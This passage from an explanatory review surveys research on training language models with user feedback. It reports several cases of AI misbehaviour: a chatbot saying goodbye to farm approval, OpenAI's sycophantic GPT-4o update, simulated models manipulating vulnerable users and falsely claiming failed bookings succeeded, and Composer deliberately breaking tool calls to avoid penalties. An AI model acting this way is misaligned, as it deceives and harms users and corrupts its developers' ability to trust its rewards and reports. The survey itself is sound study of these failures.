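where P₀ is the model's probability before training. Suppose it solves a problem correctly 20% of the time, and a reviewer writes "correct and clear" after 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. For a model that begins with this comment, a correct solution has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and a wrong one 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. It therefore answers correctly 69% of the time. Policy shaping uses the same kind of calculation.

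In a second stage, the model answers new tasks preceded by favourable comments, receives new comments on its answers, and trains on the results. Luo and colleagues tested this on mathematics and general reasoning with Qwen2.5-7B, using another language model, GPT-5-nano, to write the comments. On five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares scores for several answers to the same problem, reached 38.4% with scores from GPT-5-nano. On another set of reasoning tests, the two-stage method reached 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores.

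The model learned what the comments meant. On one mathematics test, it solved 68.5% of problems when it started from a favourable comment and 17.1% when it started from a damning one. But in the second stage, comments that praised brevity made the model's answers shorter and shorter until the researchers removed those comments.

These results show that a model can learn from words about as well as from scores, but no human user took part. Accuracy was 32.8% when GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users and 35.3% when it imitated a professional reviewer in the same set-up. The researchers also needed to know the right answers in the first stage, because they picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem.

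### Are users' complaints too noisy to learn from?

A developer first has to find the feedback in a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared hand labels for all the follow-up messages in 109 conversations with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

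Praise is also a poor guide to quality. In two large collections of conversations, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users tended to praise the model for complying when it should have refused, and some used praise to encourage it to break its rules. A method that simply promotes praised replies would reinforce this compliance.

Liu and colleagues therefore focused on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to each request, one using the user's complaint and one using only the request. A reward model given only the request scored the complaint-based reply higher in 19% of cases. When the model was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%, which is still no better than even.

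Training on these replies gave mixed results. With WildChat data, the small model Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 out of 10 on a test of short questions after training on replies based on complaints, and 6.38 after training on the others. On a test of longer, harder requests, it scored 23.4 after training on the complaint-based replies and 28.0 after training on the others. It had scored 26.0 on that test before this training, so the complaint-based replies lowered its score.

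*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports better results from complaints, but only after filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original response, along with other low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain in their user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the problem lies largely with the automatic raters. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a language model plant one small error in each, such as a reversed condition in code. They did this with four kinds of error, producing 2,000 faulty answers. Other models then tried to improve these answers, with or without a simulated user's correction. They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

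| Model revising the reply | Planted errors fixed without and with feedback | Real complaints resolved without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | 86.3% and 95.6% | 70% and 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 42.7% and 77.9% | 26% and 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong language model judging the revisions should always have preferred that one, but with the larger model's revisions it did so in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% with real complaints. The judge tended to miss faults that a model of similar ability couldn't find without help, and it tended to prefer changes in style. This could explain much of the 19% in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

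Don-Yehiya and colleagues also measured how much is lost when a complaint is reduced to a thumbs-down. In a smaller test with planted errors, the smaller model fixed 49.2% of them without feedback, 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, and 80.8% when the user explained how to fix the error.

The evidence from planted errors is strong, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each reply. The figures for real complaints are less certain. A program judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A revision can also satisfy a complaint that was mistaken. The researchers had already set aside about half of the complaints because they reflected personal taste or didn't apply to other users. They also tested revision, not training, so they haven't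 shown that a model trained on complaints would improve as much. Still, their result suggests a drawback to Jin and colleagues' filter, because a reward model that misses genuine corrections will discard some of them with the noise.

### When approval is the target

Han and colleagues tested approval as a training target on Meta's chatbot. They trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, labeling replies with a heart 1 and those without one 0, so that no reaction counted against a reply. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

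They then trained new versions to earn predicted hearts as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to a version trained with a small weight on predicted hearts than to one trained without this goal. Tripling the weight raised the increase to 28%, or roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 prompts instead of 100. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

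Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the version with the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye at every turn. The approval model had predicted hearts well for chatbots that weren't trained to get them, but it couldn't distinguish conversations that had ended well from ones the chatbot was cutting short.

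A more serious failure reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the behaviour was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

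The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

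OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off. The company went ahead because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were a weak check on a model that had learned to get good ratings. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

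Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported much worse behaviour in simulations. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, approved of encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. In another, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. It learned to tell users, who couldn't see the failure, that the booking had succeeded.

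The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Myopic learning would not have prevented this, because each conversation consisted of a single reply.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, though the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved. The second used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned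 to talk users out of booking instead.

The harm was also hard to detect. Standard tests often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Checking conversations like those used in training caught blatant harm better but often missed subtler manipulation.

These experiments show that models can learn such strategies through ordinary training if some users reward them. The experiments did not measure how many real users would do so, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The GPT-4o episode later confirmed the milder part of their warning, that training on real users' ratings can contribute to flattery, but OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable people.

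Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic, because people with real work to do soon notice when a model is cheating. Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The company training it originally discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make these errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The company fixed the first problem by counting the broken tool calls as failures. It noticed the second when the model began editing less often, and changed the reward.

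Users could notice both tricks because they didn't get the code they wanted. Users are much less likely to report a chatbot that flatters them, or one that falsely tells them their ticket is booked, at least until they find out that it isn't.
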